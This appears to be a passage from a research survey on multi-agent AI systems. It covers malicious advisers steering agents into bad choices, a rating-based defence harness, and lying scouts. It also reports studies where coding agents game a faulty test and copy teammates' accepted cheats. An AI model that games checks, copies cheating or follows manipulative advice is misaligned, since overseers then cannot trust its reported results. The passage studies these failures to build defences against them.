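A separate model, GPT-5, wrote new advice at every step. The benevolent adviser argued for the best choice, while the malicious one argued against it or for the worst choice. Both had the correct solution. The agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often the agents solved the tasks, averaged over all six.

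| Task | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Online shopping | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| All | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Shoppers with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than the 25% they would have scored by choosing listings at random. They could see all four listings themselves, so they could have restored their unadvised score by ignoring the adviser, as an agent can when messages are appended to a fully observed state. Every model did worse on average with the malicious adviser, with losses ranging from 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 48 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Skill gave little protection, as the correlation between the unadvised score and the score under malicious advice was only 0.28 across the 18 pairs of model and task, which could easily be chance.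 Results for individual models are imprecise, especially in web navigation, where Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on just four tasks.

### Following advice that the model rates badly

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate each advised action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible action). The malicious adviser's suggestions averaged −0.47 and the benevolent adviser's averaged 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise bad advice but follow it out of naive trust. The evidence for this is good in shopping and code merging but weaker in web navigation, where the models gave even the right link an average of only 0.05.

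The researchers used these ratings to build a defence, which they call a vigilance harness. It splits each decision into separate calls to the model:

1. One call reads the advice and extracts the recommended action.
2. Another rates that action, v, without seeing the advice.
3. A third chooses an action of its own, also without seeing the advice.
4. The harness updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is. If the two actions differ, it follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

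The update treats v as evidence about the adviser:

p = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

λ ← λ + 0.5 |v| (p − λ)

λ starts at 0.5. After one step, a positive rating raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v², and a negative rating lowers it to 0.5 − 0.25v². Shopping and code merging involve only one choice, so λ always ends between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent with τ = 0.7 therefore follows the adviser only if v is above 0.89, an agent with τ = 0.8 never does, and an agent with τ = 0.2 always does. This matches the results, in which agents with τ = 0.2 solved none of these tasks with a malicious adviser and all of them with a benevolent one.

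Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple warning in the agent's instructions that the advice might be manipulative.

| Defence | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness protects agents much better than the warning does, but largely by ignoring the adviser. Agents without an adviser solved 71.2% of the tasks, so the harness keeps less than 3 of the 20 points that benevolent advice had added. A lower τ would be a better compromise in the two single-choice tasks. Setting it to 0.5 reduces the solve rate with a malicious adviser from 65% to 57%, but raises it with a benevolent one from 78% to 97%. That is worthwhile unless more than about 70% of advisers are malicious. In web navigation, however, the same setting cut the solve rate with a benevolent adviser from 67% to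 33%. Agents that alternate between their own route and the adviser's may complete neither.

The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning gave more protection.

### A lone liar and a lone witness

Making agents more suspicious has a drawback when one source knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a listener uses reports from four scouts to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lies at a fixed rate. The reports overlap, so its lies eventually contradict honest reports, but nobody tells the listener that a source may be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model kept its accuracy near 85%, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

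In a second test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. More suspicion would improve results in the first test but worsen them in the second, as would voting on messages.

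### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also mislead one another when nobody is giving advice. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking here means passing an automated check by cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, which usually labelled each program "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

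Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This influence works by example and needs no attacker, because the first cheater only has to submit its own work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but in one experiment 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted seems to explain most of this first-round cheating. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was left out.

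An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The code was identical, so the label clearly matters. But the record also shows agents a method that works, which may be why many copy it even when it is marked as rejected.

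Timing affected how well honest agents could intervene. After a teammate warned them in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with labels, because seeing honest neighbours fail also encouraged some agents to cheat. On a second problem, none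 of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

The result also depends on the model. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### When copying grows or dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started with agents that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat an easily fooled program that scored their code. Other agents then saw some of their passing programs, written for different tasks. After five examples from one of these cheating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. By contrast, the OpenAI models copied in Vaid's experiments and the newer Claude model did not, so neither study supports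 a general ranking of developers.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should spread along a chain of agents. Let x be the share of cheats among passing programs. If x is small, an agent that sees k of these programs has a chance of about kx of seeing one cheat. It copies that cheat with probability θ. Without a cheat in view, it writes a passing program with probability u. The next share of cheats is therefore about kxθ/u, which is x multiplied by

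ℛ = kθ / u

Cheating grows if ℛ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, ℛ is 0.56 on easy tasks that agents pass honestly 90% of the time, and 1.67 on hard tasks that they pass honestly 30% of the time. Hard tasks are the most dangerous because they produce fewer honest successes, so cheats make up a larger share of the examples. The formula assumes that no agent cheats without an example, which was not true of Vaid's first-round teams.

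Code review by either the coder or a separate verifier reduced the number of cheats that got through. The verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions, and most verifiers accepted more cheats when they knew the code had passed its tests.

### Language models as advisers to learners

Language models also give advice to ordinary reinforcement learners. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a program that recommends actions in a grid world, where the learner must find a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. They replaced one or two of the program's skills with random actions. A deep Q-learning agent that first trained on the program's actions started well, then fell to almost no reward, and in most cases had only partly recovered after two million steps.

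They instead estimated how promising each situation was under the program's behaviour, and gave every action in that situation the same starting value. The agent therefore began with no preference for the program's mistakes. With most single flaws in the program, the agent earned about 0.9 within half a million steps, while an agent without advice stayed near zero. Even when the flawed program earned only 0.2, the agent eventually earned about 0.9. These flaws were random, however, and a hostile program could lead the agent towards situations that only looked promising.

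*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studied when a learner should ask for advice. In a simple navigation task, an agent that asked a small language model at every step earned 0.056, while one that never asked earned 0.093. The paper's method, which asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, earned 0.122 with 75 requests instead of about 3,400. Making the same number of requests early in training worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from asking rarely rather than from choosing the right moments. The method had no benefit in a second task.

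Their agent also checks advice against its own estimates before acting on it. The check let through about 47% of deliberately corrupted advice and rejected about a third of correct advice. When half the advice was corrupt, agents earned slightly more without the check.

The learner in these systems still faces an MDP, so the earlier guarantees apply. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's scores as potentials, which gives the learner protection against bad scores. It points out that systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka, which use a more general form of reward, lack this protection. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the language model's influence fade, as in ADMIRAL-DM, once the learner has surpassed it.

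When the learner is a language model in training, the reward can filter the advice. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that reinforces an answer based on an expert's hint only if that answer earns more than the model's own average, so hints that lead only to wrong answers have no effect. This works only if the reward is correct. With a faulty test like Vaid's, an answer that followed a hint to cheat would earn more than an honest one, and training would reinforce it.

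### Which MDP results still apply

The coin-toss limit in the two-door case also applies to a language-model agent, however capable, because the limit depends only on what the agent has seen and heard.

Guarantees of recovery from bad advice do not extend to language-model agents. ADMIRAL-DM recovers because experience keeps correcting its Q-values. A language model with fixed parameters has no such update, and no theorem ensures that later evidence will outweigh earlier false advice. However, the influence may end with the conversation. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

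Methods that weight or average advice need numbers. The vigilance harness supplies them by reducing a persuasive paragraph to an action and a rating. PROP checks an adviser's predictions against the costs the agent actually incurs, but the harness uses only the model's own ratings, so it has no comparable guarantee. If the model rates an action wrongly, its assessment of the adviser who recommended it will also be wrong.

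Defences against Byzantine agents, such as Krum and voting, work worst because they assume a limit on the number of bad agents. If one member of a team of ten cheats and the cheat is accepted into the record, copying at Vaid's rate of 94% would turn eight or nine of the other nine into cheaters by the next round. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake without copying each other. When Anthropic started 30 of them at once on a programming project, 18 gave their branch the same name. Agreement among ten such agents is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent advisers.
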